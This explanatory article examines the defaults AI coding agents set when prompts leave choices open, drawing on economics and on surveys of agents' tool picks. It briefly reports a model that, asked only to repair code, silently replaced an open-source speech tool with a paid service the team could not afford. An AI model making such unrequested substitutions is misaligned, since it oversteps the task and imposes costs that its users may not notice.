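# Defaults set by AI coding agents and the later choices they close off

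## What is a coding agent's default, and when does it close off a later choice?

A coding agent is a program built on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that writes files, installs packages and runs commands to carry out a software task. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are well-known examples. The user describes the software in ordinary language, and the agent works until it has something that runs. In 2022 language models mostly completed single lines for programmers and had almost no influence on a program's overall design. *Architecture Without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) recounts that tools were editing several files at once by 2024, and that agents that could build a whole project from one request arrived in 2025. Agents now make decisions that programmers used to make, such as where an application keeps its data and how its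 users log in. Some of these decisions remain easy to revise, but others become so hard to revise that they are in effect final.

### From a request to a running app

Suppose the owner of a small clinic asks a coding agent for "a booking app with login". The agent plans the work, picks a programming language and a web framework (ready-made code for serving pages), writes the pages and database tables, and downloads packages of other people's code. It then starts the app, reads the error messages and corrects its mistakes. Soon patients can book. The owner asked for two features, and the agent decided everything else. It set up a hosted database (one run by an outside company) in a US region. It wrote the login system by hand instead of using an established service. It also gave every record a sequential numeric ID, so the first patient is 1 and the next is 2.

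The owner's request is an open prompt, which states the feature wanted but not the tool, setting or design. An agent's default is what it puts in place when a request leaves a choice open. Software can't run with required details missing. The command that creates the database needs a region, and the patient table needs some kind of ID. The agent can ask the owner, or it can build the app so that the choice stays open for a while. Otherwise, it has to choose for itself. Scott Logic's *Default values in code and configuration* (2018) recommends that programmers who write code for other programmers supply no default for important parameters, so that whoever uses the code must choose. An agent that has to hand over a working app does not have that option.

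Konrad and colleagues give almost the same example as the clinic's. A developer who types "a todo app with auth" (a to-do list with login) gets a database, a login method and a hosting arrangement, with no record of why they were chosen. They also had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot three times, changing only the prompt. For a bot that answers product questions from a list, the agent wrote 141 lines of code and kept the data in a plain text file. For a bot that had to answer in a fixed format, it wrote 472 lines. For a bot with tools for searching, looking up accounts and passing a customer to a human, it wrote 827 lines and added a SQLite database. None of the prompts, as the paper summarises them, mentions a database or a web framework, yet the agent added a database to the third bot and used the Express framework for all three. Konrad and colleagues offer the exercise only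 as an illustration, and one build per prompt cannot show how regularly a given wording leads to a given design.

Programmers also use "default" approvingly. *Sensible Default* (Martin Fowler, 2026) describes a practice known to work well, which a team follows unless its circumstances call for something else and reassesses in each new context. The team can only do this if it knows the default exists, whereas the clinic owner has a working booking page and may never learn that the database has a region.

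### Deletions, bad settings and choices that harden

If the agent ran a command that deleted the clinic's appointments, that would be a destructive action. The harm would be immediate, reception would notice it by the next morning, and the clinic could restore the appointments from a backup, if one existed.

Suppose instead that the agent let logins on the shared reception computer last for thirty days. This is a bad setting, because the wrong person may read a patient's record while it is in place. But correcting it only means changing one number, which takes about as much work in the third year as on the first day.

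The numeric IDs work on the first day, and the agent could replace them in minutes. A year later, they appear in links that the clinic has emailed to patients, on printed invoices, and in the files of a laboratory that returns test results by patient number. Nobody has made a second decision about the IDs, but using them was a hard-to-reverse choice, meaning one that becomes much harder to change once data, code or outside users rely on it.

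One default can fit more than one of these descriptions. The hand-written login may contain a flaw that one line can fix, while the way it stores accounts makes the whole system a lot of work to replace. The distinction matters mainly because different safeguards catch different problems. A confirmation step before every deletion would protect the appointments, and a security scan might catch the thirty-day login. A column of whole numbers would trigger neither, because it is ordinary code that works.

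### Switching cost and foreclosure

Switching cost is everything spent in moving from one option to another, including work, downtime and lost data. For a choice inside an application it has roughly three parts, each of which grows with time *t*:

C(*t*) = cost of converting stored data + cost of reworking dependent code + cost of bringing outside users along

In *First Kill the Architects* (pragdave, 2003), the programmer Dave Thomas described a talk in which Fowler used databases to make this point. To change a database's schema, the plan of its tables and columns, a team has to alter the database, the code that uses it and all the data already in it. On the clinic's first day, there is no data to alter. Fowler's example didn't cover changes the laboratory would have to make, which are often the hardest to get because the laboratory has its own software and priorities.

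The gain from switching, G, is how much more the alternative would be worth than the present option over the remaining life of the app. An alternative becomes a foreclosed choice when the cost of switching, C, was below G at the start but has since risen above it, so that switching is no longer worthwhile. Suppose a database in the clinic's own country would be worth 40 hours of work to the owner, through simpler paperwork and fewer worried patients. Before launch, the change takes half an hour. After a year of bookings, it takes 60 hours of copying, checking and reconnecting, plus a weekend offline. The provider still offers the other region, but a sensible owner now leaves the data where they are.

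Whether a choice is closed off in this sense depends on G and C, and both can change. A new rule on where health records may be stored could raise G from 40 hours to 400. That would make the move worthwhile again, but the clinic would have to do work it could have avoided. C can also fall, since agents can now translate code from one programming language to another. Willison (2026) quotes a remark that programming languages "used to be LOCK IN, and they're increasingly not so".

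The rise in C is also easy to miss as it happens. Wirfs-Brock (2011), in *Agile Architecture Myths 2*, criticises the advice to put off design decisions until "the last responsible moment". On complex projects, decisions that looked local often affected people working elsewhere, and the way she had coded one feature could dictate the style of later ones. Waiting for the right moment made her think there would always be time to change course. An owner who does not know that the agent has made a decision is less able to notice that moment passing than the programmers she described, who knew a decision was pending.

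### Option value

If change gets harder with time, it can be worth giving something up early to keep it easy. Economists worked out this reasoning for land use in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, considered developments whose environmental damage is uncertain and cannot be undone. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planners who treat the average of the possible outcomes as certain will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

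The reason is easiest to see in numbers. In an example from the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a forest left standing for good is worth 320 if it turns out to hold something precious, such as valuable genetic material, and 60 if it does not. Keeping it for now and clearing it later for farmland is worth 140. Assume even odds. A planner who works with averages values permanent preservation at 190. But a planner who waits will find out which case is real, and will then keep the forest in the good case (320) and clear it in the bad one (140), for an average of 230. The averaging planner has undervalued the standing forest by 40, and will sometimes send in the bulldozers when waiting was the better course. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form, where "keep" and "clear" stand for the uncertain later benefits of each course:

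option value = E[max(keep, clear)] − max(E[keep], E[clear])

E is the expected value, or probability-weighted average. In the first term, the decision can depend on what is learned, while in the second it is fixed in advance. The difference is never negative. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) distinguishes this quantity, the value of learning for someone who has waited, from a related one in investment theory, the net value of waiting itself. For software, it is enough to define option value broadly as the value of still being able to choose differently after learning more.

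A clinic cannot put off building its app for a year to learn more about its needs, but it can usually pay for a design that is easier to change. Suppose a flexible design takes 2 more units of work to build than a fixed one, but changing it later takes 5 units instead of 30. If there is a 20% chance that the clinic's needs will change, the expected extra work is 0.2 × 30 = 6 units for the fixed design and 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 3 units for the flexible one.

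| Chance that needs change | Expected cost, fixed design | Expected cost, flexible design |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 8% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 6 | 3 |
| 50% | 15 | 4.5 |

The two designs break even when the chance of change is 8%, because the expected saving (8% of 25 units) then equals the extra 2 units. Nobody knows the true chance for a new booking app, but the owner only has to judge whether it is clearly above or below 8%, which is much easier. If the chance is 20%, the most likely outcome is still that nothing changes and the extra 2 units bring no return. A builder who plans for the most likely outcome will therefore choose the fixed design, which is the worse choice on average.

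The answer depends heavily on the assumed cost of 30 for altering the fixed design. If better tools cut that cost to 10, the break-even chance rises to 40%, and the fixed design becomes cheaper when the chance of change is 20%. This could plausibly happen for some kinds of work. *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026) mentions a group that reproduced the behaviour of a compiler for COBOL, an old programming language, in three days with 70,000 lines of new code. The calculation also assumes that the owner will find out when needs have changed. The OECD chapter points out that delay gains nothing where ignorance cannot be resolved. Likewise, a design that is cheap to change is worth little more to an owner who never learns of a reason to change it.

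### Architecture and one-way doors

Programmers reached much the same idea from practice. They call the most important parts of a system's design its architecture, but have long argued over which parts those are. Fowler, in *Software Architecture Guide*, credits the computer scientist Ralph Johnson with the view that architecture consists of the decisions "you wish you could get right early in a project". People wish this about decisions they expect to be hard to change. By that definition, the clinic's ID format is part of the architecture and the colour of its buttons is not, even if the owner spends more time choosing the colour.

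In his 2003 magazine column *Who needs an Architect?*, Fowler argued that an architect should remove architecture by finding ways to make decisions reversible. A building's basement is hard to move, but he saw no theoretical reason why anything in software should be hard to change. In practice, making each decision reversible takes extra effort, the 2 units in the calculation above. If a team did this for every decision in an app, most of its effort would go toward changes that never come, so someone has to choose which decisions to keep reversible.

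Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, argued in his letter to shareholders for 2015 that the way a decision is made should depend on whether it can be reversed. He called decisions that are irreversible, or nearly so, one-way doors, and said they call for slow deliberation and wide consultation. Most decisions are two-way doors, which can be reversed, and one person or a small group should make them quickly. Bezos worried chiefly that large companies apply the slow procedure to everything and stop inventing. He added in a footnote that companies that habitually use the quick procedure for one-way decisions "go extinct before they get large", but he conceded some survivorship bias and gave no data.

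The footnote describes the clinic's situation rather well. Konrad and colleagues observe that agents settle in seconds what teams deliberate over for days, and deliver framework, database, login and hosting as one package. The agent chooses the database's region as quickly as the button colour. The numeric IDs were a two-way door on the day the agent chose them, so a reviewer who asked only "can we undo this?" would rightly have answered yes. But software choices can become harder to reverse over time, so it is more useful to ask how hard the choice will be to undo once the clinic has a year of patients.

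### Why people keep a default

The owner could still overrule the agent on the first day, when that is easy, but research on defaults in other fields gives reasons to expect that many owners will not. *Framing the Default* lists effort and implied endorsement among the usual explanations. Keeping the default takes little or no effort, and people read a preselected option as a recommendation. Implied endorsement should strongly influence a clinic owner who turned to the agent for lack of technical knowledge. Inattention is another reason. Scott Logic warns that programmers easily use a default without realising it, and Fowler quotes Andrej Karpathy, the experienced programmer who coined the term "vibe coding", as saying "I 'Accept All' always, I don't read the diffs anymore" (diffs are the listings of what the agent has changed).

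Defaults can have large effects. In an organ-donation study cited in *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), 82% of participants chose to donate when donation was the default, and 42% did when not donating was the default. When participants had to choose without a default, 79% chose to donate, so the default of not donating apparently held back many people who were willing. The paper also reports that later research has found smaller and less consistent effects. These percentages do not carry over to coding agents, because participants in such experiments had the choice in front of them, whereas the clinic owner may never see the region or the ID format. Direct measurements of acceptance exist for coding agents.

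## What do agents pick when the prompt leaves the choice open?

The effect of people keeping defaults depends on what those defaults are. If agents gave nearly every clinic the same database, a fault or price rise in it would affect nearly all of them, whereas neighbouring clinics would have little in common if agents picked at random. Since early 2026, two companies have run coding agents on thousands of open prompts and counted the picks. One, Amplifying, sells toolmakers measurements of how often agents select their products and advice on raising that number. The other, Armature, discloses in *Which tools do Claude Code, Codex and Cursor choose?* (2026) that it "sells growth services to dev tools". Both firms therefore gain if toolmakers believe that agents' picks matter and that vendors can influence them, which is a reason to be more cautious about the firms' interpretations than about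 their raw counts.

### Claude Code's picks in early 2026

Ong and Vikati (2026) collected 2,430 replies from Claude Code for *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Amplifying's first survey. They prepared four new projects: a project-management site built with the web framework Next.js, a data-processing service in Python, an invoice app that runs entirely in the browser, and a small command-line tool. They wrote five prompts for each of 20 categories of tool, such as databases, payments and login. Typical prompts were "i need a database, what should i use" and "add user authentication", and none named a product. Some categories didn't suit some projects (a command-line tool doesn't need a payment processor), which left 270 pairings of prompt and project. Three Claude models, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, answered each pairing three times. They restored the project after every prompt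 so that one pick could not influence the next.

The agents made an identifiable main pick in 2,073 of the replies. In more than half of the other 357, they asked a question or for permission to go ahead.

In some categories, one tool took nearly all the picks. GitHub Actions, a service that tests and releases code automatically, took 93.8% of the picks in its category, and Stripe took 91.4% of the picks for payments. In the two JavaScript web projects, Claude Code chose the hosting company Vercel every time. In the Python project, it chose a different host, Railway, 82% of the time. It never made a traditional cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services, its main pick for hosting.

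Database picks were less one-sided. PostgreSQL, a free database that a team can run itself or rent from many hosts, took 58.4% of 125 picks. Supabase, a hosted service that combines a database with login and file storage, took 24%, and SQLite, which keeps a whole database in one file, took 16%. Supabase is built on PostgreSQL, so about 82% of the picks would have stored data in PostgreSQL. The type of project had a large effect. PostgreSQL led in the Next.js and Python projects, with 90% and 77%, while Supabase took 70% in the browser-only app, which had no server. MongoDB, a well-known database that stores records as documents instead of table rows, was never the main pick, although Claude Code offered it as an alternative 17 times.

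Claude Code's most common choice overall was to write the component itself, which it did in 252 cases (12% of the total). It did so in 69% of its picks for feature flags (switches that turn a feature on for some users and off for others) and 48% of its picks for login. In the Python project it wrote the login code by hand every time, but in the Next.js project it used an existing package, NextAuth.js, 91% of the time. The clinic's hand-written login would therefore be normal in a Python project but unusual in a Next.js one, and the owner probably did not choose the kind of project either.

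### How far to trust the counts

A separate copy of Claude Code read each reply and extracted the main pick. Ong and Vikati checked 50 of these extractions by hand and found that about 85% were accurate. Errors at that rate barely affect a 94% share, but they could change the order in a close category. They also reread 50 of the replies labelled as custom code and judged about 80% to be genuine builds. If that sample is typical, the true number of custom builds is nearer 200 than 252.

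Extraction can also hide a choice. In the survey's worked example, the agent answers the database question by recommending PostgreSQL together with Drizzle, a package that JavaScript code uses to read and write a database. Only Drizzle is recorded as the main pick, although the agent also chose the database.

A high share also doesn't show that a tool is good. Agents may pick GitHub Actions because it is the best choice for these projects, or because it appears most often in the code the models learned from. Ong and Vikati say their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

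The wording of the prompts matters more for the clinic, whose owner asked for a booking app and never mentioned a database. Someone who asks "i need a database, what should i use" already knows there is a choice to make. Many of the survey's prompts therefore measure what Claude Code recommends when a user raises the subject, which may differ from what it installs unasked. The chatbot in Konrad and colleagues' exercise, to which Claude Code added SQLite unasked, is closer to the owner's situation, but it is a single example.

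### What changed with a newer model

Anthropic has since released newer models than the three in the February survey. *What Fable Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) repeated the survey's prompts and projects with Fable 5 in July and obtained 810 replies. The leading pick stayed the same in 13 of the categories compared and changed in 6.

| Category | Leading pick, February survey | Leading pick, Fable 5 |
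|---|---|---|
| Automated testing and release | GitHub Actions, 94% | GitHub Actions, 100% |
| Payments | Stripe, 91% | Stripe, 100% |
| Databases | PostgreSQL, 58% | PostgreSQL, 53% |
| File storage | Amazon S3, 33% | Amazon S3, 30% |
| Login | custom code, 48% | custom code, 64% |
| Caching | Redis, 42% | custom code, 57% |

The main change was a move toward custom code, which rose from 11% of picks with Sonnet 4.5 to 21.4% with Fable 5. The clearest example is caching, which means storing recent results to avoid fetching them again. Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache in these tests and usually added Redis, a separate caching program. Fable 5 wrote its own in most cases. In about a third of all its custom builds, Fable 5 also named a product that could replace the code later. The products that agents continued to pick tended to do things a model can't do by writing code, such as moving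 money or running software on someone else's machines.

Fable 5 also tended to choose a type of database without choosing a host. In 40% of its database replies, it named no hosting provider. The host determines which regions the clinic can use, so an answer of "PostgreSQL" leaves one of the owner's most important questions unanswered. If the owner then asks the agent to put the app online, the agent may choose a default host as well.

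### Other agents and other languages

The first two surveys covered only Claude Code. Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, gave the same 60 prompts to Claude Code (running Opus 4.6) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.3). The prompts covered 12 categories and five projects, and each agent answered three times, for 1,470 replies. This time, a person reviewed every reply after an automated first pass and corrected 224 of the extracted picks.

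The two agents had the same leading pick in seven of the 12 categories. In six of those seven, the shared pick was custom code, so each agent would write its own component and the two components would differ. The leading pick also often had a small share. For rate limiting, which stops one user from flooding a service with requests, custom code led with 32% for Codex and 33% for Claude Code. If those picks were independent, both agents would write custom code in reply to the same prompt about one time in nine (0.32 × 0.33 ≈ 0.11).

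When the agents' top picks differed, the gaps were sometimes wide. Claude Code recommended Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser, in 63% of relevant replies, and Codex in 13%. Anthropic owns Bun, but Ong stresses that one cannot infer the cause from the gap. For sending text messages and phone alerts, Claude Code chose Twilio in 59% of replies and Codex in 25%. For running code on servers close to users, Codex chose Cloudflare Workers in 49% and Claude Code in 9%.

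An established convention in a project's framework could make the agents' choices match again. For user permissions, both agents mostly wrote custom code in four of the projects. In the fifth, built with the Ruby on Rails framework, both usually chose Pundit, an existing Rails package (80% for Codex and 73% for Claude Code).

The language of the prompt also affects what agents pick. In *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, Ong and Vikati (2026) put 60 questions to three models in English and then in Chinese, and collected 1,860 replies. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and two from Beijing companies, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, each running in its maker's coding agent. In English, each pair of models had the same top pick on 59% to 63% of prompts.

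Translation changed many of the answers. Some of that change is ordinary variation, because a model asked the same question twice in the same language doesn't always repeat itself. Ong and Vikati give both rates in the data companion to the study:

| Model | Leading pick changes when the prompt is repeated | Leading pick changes when the prompt is translated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21% | 30% |
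| Kimi K3 | 30% | 47% |
| GLM-5.2 | 35% | 61% |

When prompted in Chinese, the models often gave one recommendation for users in China and another for users elsewhere. This can be useful because some Western services do not work in China. But every request came from a US internet address, and the language was almost the only clue to where the users might be, so the models could recommend a text-message service meant for Shanghai to a Chinese-speaking clinic owner in Vancouver. The researchers chose categories with a serious Chinese alternative, so the effect is probably smaller across software in general. The prompt's language made little difference for Stripe, which appeared in every English reply about payments and in at least 90% of each model's Chinese replies.

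### Three agents at work on the same task

Armature's study is the largest of these, and its agents had to implement the change as well as recommend a tool. It covers 16,893 sessions with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, using 1,163 prompt variations. The company begins with two of these sessions. In the first, someone with no software background told Claude Code that a travel app lost whatever they typed into it. The agent worked out that the app needed a database and proposed Neon, a company that hosts PostgreSQL. In the second, a senior engineer working on a different app asked Cursor for a fully managed database with predictable costs, and Cursor also proposed Neon. The first user is much like the clinic owner, who knows what the app should do but not which part is missing.

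Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026), an article by another developer-tools company, summarises Armature's method and results. Armature wrote prompts in the style of four kinds of user, from people who can only describe a symptom to engineers at large companies with compliance rules. One copy of Google's Gemini model played the user in follow-up messages, while another validated the sessions and identified the winning vendor. Pinggy gives both 75 repositories and 51 codebases without explaining the difference, while Armature gives 75. The 51 may be the projects behind the published results, but that is a guess.

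Those results come from 5,292 sessions, fewer than a third of the total. If the omitted sessions differ, for example because agents stopped to ask a question more often, the percentages may not reflect how the agents usually behave.

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all chose the same vendor in only 42% of cases. When asked to add a voice assistant, Claude Code favoured Twilio, Codex favoured OpenAI's Realtime API, and Cursor favoured Vapi. Across the three agents combined, Stripe accounted for nine out of ten payment picks, Neon for 66% of database picks and Amazon S3 for 45% of file-storage picks. Claude Code wrote its own component in 19% of the sessions where that was possible, compared with about 10% for the other two.

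Armature recorded vendors, while Amplifying's February and Fable surveys usually recorded the technology. An app that keeps its data in PostgreSQL at Neon would count as Neon in Armature's results and as PostgreSQL in the surveys. This can explain why Neon got 66% in Armature's results but hardly figured among the main picks in the surveys, where PostgreSQL led. In the Fable survey, Neon got no main picks, but the model suggested it as a host or an alternative in 27% of its database replies. When Ong and Vikati asked in English about managed and distributed databases for their comparison of languages, Neon was the most common pick of both Claude Sonnet 5 (45%) and Kimi K3 (50%). The clinic needs to know both the technology, which affects how hard the data are to move, and the vendor, which holds the data.

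### Why predictable agents can still disagree

Claude Code was fairly consistent. In the February survey, the same model made the same pick in all three runs for 73% of prompts, and in two of the three for another 25%. All three runs matched for 80% of database prompts and 60% of login prompts. Rewording a question changed the leading tool in about a quarter of cases. Three different agents agreed much less often, 42% of the time in Armature's study and 47% of the time on the English prompts that all three models answered in Amplifying's comparison of languages. We would expect this gap if each agent had its own default tools, but the studies used different tasks and models, so comparing these figures with the 73% is only a rough guide.

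A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose that three vendors offer a service and that an agent picks them with probabilities *p₁*, *p₂* and *p₃*. A second agent's probabilities are *q₁*, *q₂* and *q₃*. Then:

chance that one agent repeats itself = *p₁*² + *p₂*² + *p₃*²

chance that two agents agree = *p₁q₁* + *p₂q₂* + *p₃q₃*

Agents can each choose consistently and still rarely agree with one another. Suppose each agent chooses among three vendors, picking its favourite 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time. Two runs of the same agent will then match about 82% of the time, but runs of two agents with different favourites will match only about 9% of the time.

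Whether this produces variety across many apps depends on which agents people use. The table shows how often two apps picked at random would depend on the same vendor, assuming three agents with these habits.

| Agents' favourites | How users divide among the agents | Chance that two apps share a vendor |
|---|---|---|
| All different | evenly | 33% |
| All different | 80%, 10% and 10% | 57% |
| All the same | in any proportion | 82% |

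Payments resemble the bottom row, since nearly every agent tested chooses Stripe. A user who changes agents will probably end up with Stripe again, and a Stripe outage would affect apps built with any of those agents. Voice assistants are closer to the first two rows, because the agents disagree. That disagreement keeps several vendors in business, but only while no single agent has most of the users. A shared choice also has advantages, because a widely used tool tends to have better documentation and more people who can fix problems with it.

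The clinic owner uses one agent and sees one answer, so variety across the market does little for them. The owner may have picked a hosting company by picking Codex over Claude Code. Some products tie the two choices more closely. Amplifying reported by October 2026 that Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, build apps on OpenAI's own platform by default instead of on outside services. Ong suggests that users research the choice themselves when agents disagree. That is sensible advice, but the owner would have to think of asking a second agent.

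An agent's preferred package can also change abruptly from one model to the next. In the February survey's Next.js project, Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma in 79% of its picks for a database library, while Opus 4.6 always chose Drizzle, a newer alternative. These figures come from at most 15 replies per model, but Fable 5 later also preferred Drizzle, by 13 picks to one. When users move to a new model, many new apps may use a different package within weeks, while the apps that the old model built stay as they are. A count of all existing software would then show a mixture of the two packages, even if nearly all of each month's new apps used the same one.

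These results don't establish that agents have made software less varied. Programmers follow fashions too, and many would have chosen Stripe and PostgreSQL without help. To measure the agents' effect, researchers would have to give the same projects to human teams and count their choices the same way. Neither Amplifying nor Armature included a human group in these comparisons.

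## Why do agents pick what they pick?

The surveys don't show whether agents choose a tool such as Stripe for its merits, its familiarity or some other reason. The reason matters to the clinic owner. The owner can probably keep a database that the agent picked because it suits small booking apps, but a second opinion is worth getting if the agent picked it because the agent's maker sells it.

### Training data

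A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing and code. If most programs in that collection use one library (a package of ready-made code) for a job, the model learns to expect that library whenever the job comes up. A setting called temperature, *T*, can then widen the leader's advantage. If the model has learned a probability *pᵢ* for each option, then:

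chance of picking option *i* = *pᵢ*^(1/*T*) ÷ Σ *pⱼ*^(1/*T*)

Suppose a model has learned probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for three libraries. At a temperature of 1, it picks them at those rates. At 0.5, it picks the first 78% of the time and the last only 2%, so a popular library can make up a larger share of the model's answers than of its training data.

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models. When starting new projects, the freely downloadable models kept returning to the same few libraries, while the commercial models varied more. Default temperature may explain some of this difference, since it was 0.6 to 0.7 for the downloadable models and 1 for the commercial ones.

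The researchers also gave the models 525 Python tasks without naming the libraries in the reference solutions, and collected three answers to each. All eight models relied most on NumPy for calculation, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts. NumPy appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions don't use it. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a task can have several good solutions. The prompt told the models to use an outside library, but looser wording gave similar results. Each model used 32 to 39 libraries, about as many as the 34 in the reference solutions, although Twist and colleagues find the number surprisingly low.

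Their test of programming languages gives stronger evidence. They described five projects for which Python is usually a poor fit, such as a trading platform that must react very fast, and had each model write the opening code 100 times. Python was still the leading choice in 58% of cases. No model used Rust, a language designed for fast and memory-safe programs. When they asked the same models to rank the best languages for these projects, the rankings only weakly predicted which languages the models used, so it is hard to argue that the models wrote Python simply because they judged it best. The clinic owner could likewise ask which database is best, then ask for a booking app and get one that uses a different database.

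A programming language's popularity also affects how well the generated code works. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 3,011 programming puzzles in each of nine languages. The strongest model, DeepSeek-V3, solved 79.81% on the first try in Python, but 24.31% in Erlang and 20.82% in Racket, two rarely used languages. Many of the failures in rarely used languages were programs that did not compile, which suggests that the models had not mastered the basic grammar.

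The researchers then had coding tools build 17 ordinary apps, including a ticket-booking system, with six combinations of frameworks. They passed error messages back to the tools but gave no other help. Popular combinations such as React with Express often worked within three attempts. SolidJS with Actix, a rarer combination, often needed more than five attempts or never worked.

The prompts named the language or framework, so these experiments measure how well models work with a tool, not which tool they would choose. But they do provide a good reason for choosing popular tools. A clinic owner who can't repair code is better off with a common framework that works on the second attempt than with a faster one that still fails on the sixth. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

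Gu and colleagues suspect that AI tools make popular frameworks more popular. Developers find that the tools work better with these frameworks and use them more, and the code they publish then becomes training data for later models. Boris Cherny, the founding engineer of Claude Code, has described how his team built the product with tools that "the model was already fluent in", according to Ong's *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*. But popular tools were attracting users long before AI, through better documentation and larger communities, and Gu and colleagues could not separate the models' effect from those older advantages.

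How often a tool appears in training data can't alone explain every pick. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) collected code from seven models for 30 kinds of job that need an outside service or library. For cloud hosting, more than 30% of the code used Amazon, which held 32% of the market, but only 2% used Microsoft's Azure, which held 23%. Market share may be a poor measure of how often a service appears in training data, since large companies keep much of their code private. Agents can also pick newer tools over older ones. In Amplifying's February survey, Claude Code picked Zustand, a package for keeping track of what an app is displaying, 57 times and never picked Redux, which had been the standard choice for years.

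Ong attributes such shifts to more recent training data and calls training data the biggest driver of agents' picks. His evidence is that rewording a request usually leaves the pick unchanged. This shows that wording has a limited effect, but not that training data is the main cause, because the maker's later fine-tuning and the product's built-in instructions also stay the same when a user rewords a request.

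### The code already in the project

Ong reports that Claude Code's built-in instructions tell it to "use existing libraries and utilities" and to follow the patterns it finds in a project. This helps explain why the kind of project had such a large effect on database and login picks. An agent that adds payments to a Python app will look for a payment library that works with Python, and it will usually keep the existing database.

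Zhang and colleagues measured how often models keep a service that the code already uses. They gave the seven models working or deliberately damaged programs and asked for a repair, a translation into Java, new tests, a new feature or the removal of unused code. The models switched to another provider's service in 2% of 571,057 replies. The rate was 0.3% when they added tests or features, and highest for repairs and translations, where they often rewrote whole passages.

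Even a rare replacement can matter. One of the researchers had asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a program that used Dragonfly, an open-source speech-recognition tool. The model rewrote the program to use Google Speech Recognition, a paid service for which the team had no budget. In a test, 87% of participants did not notice a replacement of this kind and accepted the code.

When the owner first asks for a booking app, there is no existing code to follow, so the instruction to imitate the project has no effect. The agent's first choices depend on other influences.

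### The wording of the request

A prompt's wording matters most when it changes what the program must do. In Konrad and colleagues' chatbot exercise, the most demanding prompt produced almost six times as much code as the simplest. The second bot had to keep to a fixed format, so Claude Code added a checker, a retry routine for bad answers and a fallback for repeated failure. The third bot needed code to carry out each of its actions and used its database to keep track of the conversation.

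Some of these additions may become unnecessary. Konrad and colleagues expect the format checker to shrink as models get better at producing the right format, but a program that acts on a model's requests will always need code to perform the actions. They also concede that their prompts hinted at a design, and they recommend testing vaguer ones. The clinic owner's request is vaguer than any of their three prompts.

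Asking for impartiality seems to do little good. Zhang and colleagues tested several extra instructions on a smaller set of prompts, chosen to include many that had previously led a model to replace a service. Without these instructions, the models replaced the service in about 30% of replies. Asking them to answer from a fair and objective perspective raised the rate to about 44%, while telling them to keep the particular service lowered it to about 10%. For code written from scratch, the only instruction that clearly spread the picks among more providers was to write several versions, each with a different service. This costs more and leaves the user to choose.

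The owner will probably get more from "store patient data in this country" than from "choose the best database without bias", because the first request rules out some options. With the second, the model still picks from all of them as it usually would. But to make the first request, the owner has to know that the location of the data is a choice.

### Web search

An agent that can search the web does not have to rely on what its model learned in training. In Ong's comparison of Codex and Claude Code, only the published sample replies from Codex end with lists of web sources. When a user asked for a faster way to run the project's JavaScript, Claude Code recommended Bun. Codex recommended staying with Node.js, the established program for the job, and noted that Vercel still listed its support for Bun as a test version. Codex cited a Vercel page on this point, so the search may well have affected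 its answer. However, the comparison included no runs with search switched off, and Codex might have chosen Node.js anyway.

Search can also correct stale facts. Both agents described the free plan of Statsig, a service for feature flags and experiments. Codex gave the monthly allowance as 2 million events and listed Statsig's pricing page among its sources. Claude Code gave it as 500 million and cited no source. A clinic budgeting with the wrong figure could misjudge its costs.

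But many of the pages an agent finds come from vendors. Most of the sources Codex cited when it recommended Statsig were vendors' documentation and price lists, including Statsig's. Ong reports that Stripe, Supabase and Vercel now publish documentation designed for AI models to read. This probably makes the agents' code more reliable, and it also gives companies a way to influence picks without waiting for a new model.

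### Built-in instructions and templates

Ong examined published copies of the built-in instructions for Claude Code and Codex and found no preferred frameworks in either, although many developers suspect that agents follow hidden instructions about which products to recommend. Other parts of an agent's setup can still influence its choice. Codex's cloud workspace comes with Node.js, Python and the software needed to connect to PostgreSQL, SQLite and MySQL databases. An agent can use these without an installation step that might fail. Ong considers this preinstalled software a plausible influence but has not tested its effect separately.

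Konrad and colleagues surveyed six coding tools and describe five mechanisms by which such products shape a program's design:

- **Model selection.** Different models write differently structured code, so switching models can change the design.
- **Division of work.** When an agent assigns files to several helper agents, it also decides where one part of the program ends and another begins.
- **Default configuration.** If the user has written no rules, the agent falls back on habits from training.
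- **Templates.** A ready-made starting project fixes the framework, database, login and hosting before the user types anything.
- **Connection standards.** The method an agent uses to reach outside tools can become part of the finished program.

Templates are the clearest explanation for an agent's choices, because they settle those choices before the model receives the request. Bolt.new, Lovable and v0, which build apps from a description, all default to React, TypeScript and Tailwind. This shared default makes it easy to find someone to maintain an app, but a security flaw in any part of it would affect many apps at once.

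Users and vendors can add their own instructions. A team can put "Use Zustand for state" in a file the agent reads before it starts, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Vercel distributes more than 40 rules for writing React code, which users can install in Claude Code, Codex or Cursor with one command. OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-5 suggests web tools including Next.js and Tailwind. Developers copy such suggestions into their own templates and blog posts, and some of that text probably ends up in later training data.

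### Commercial ties

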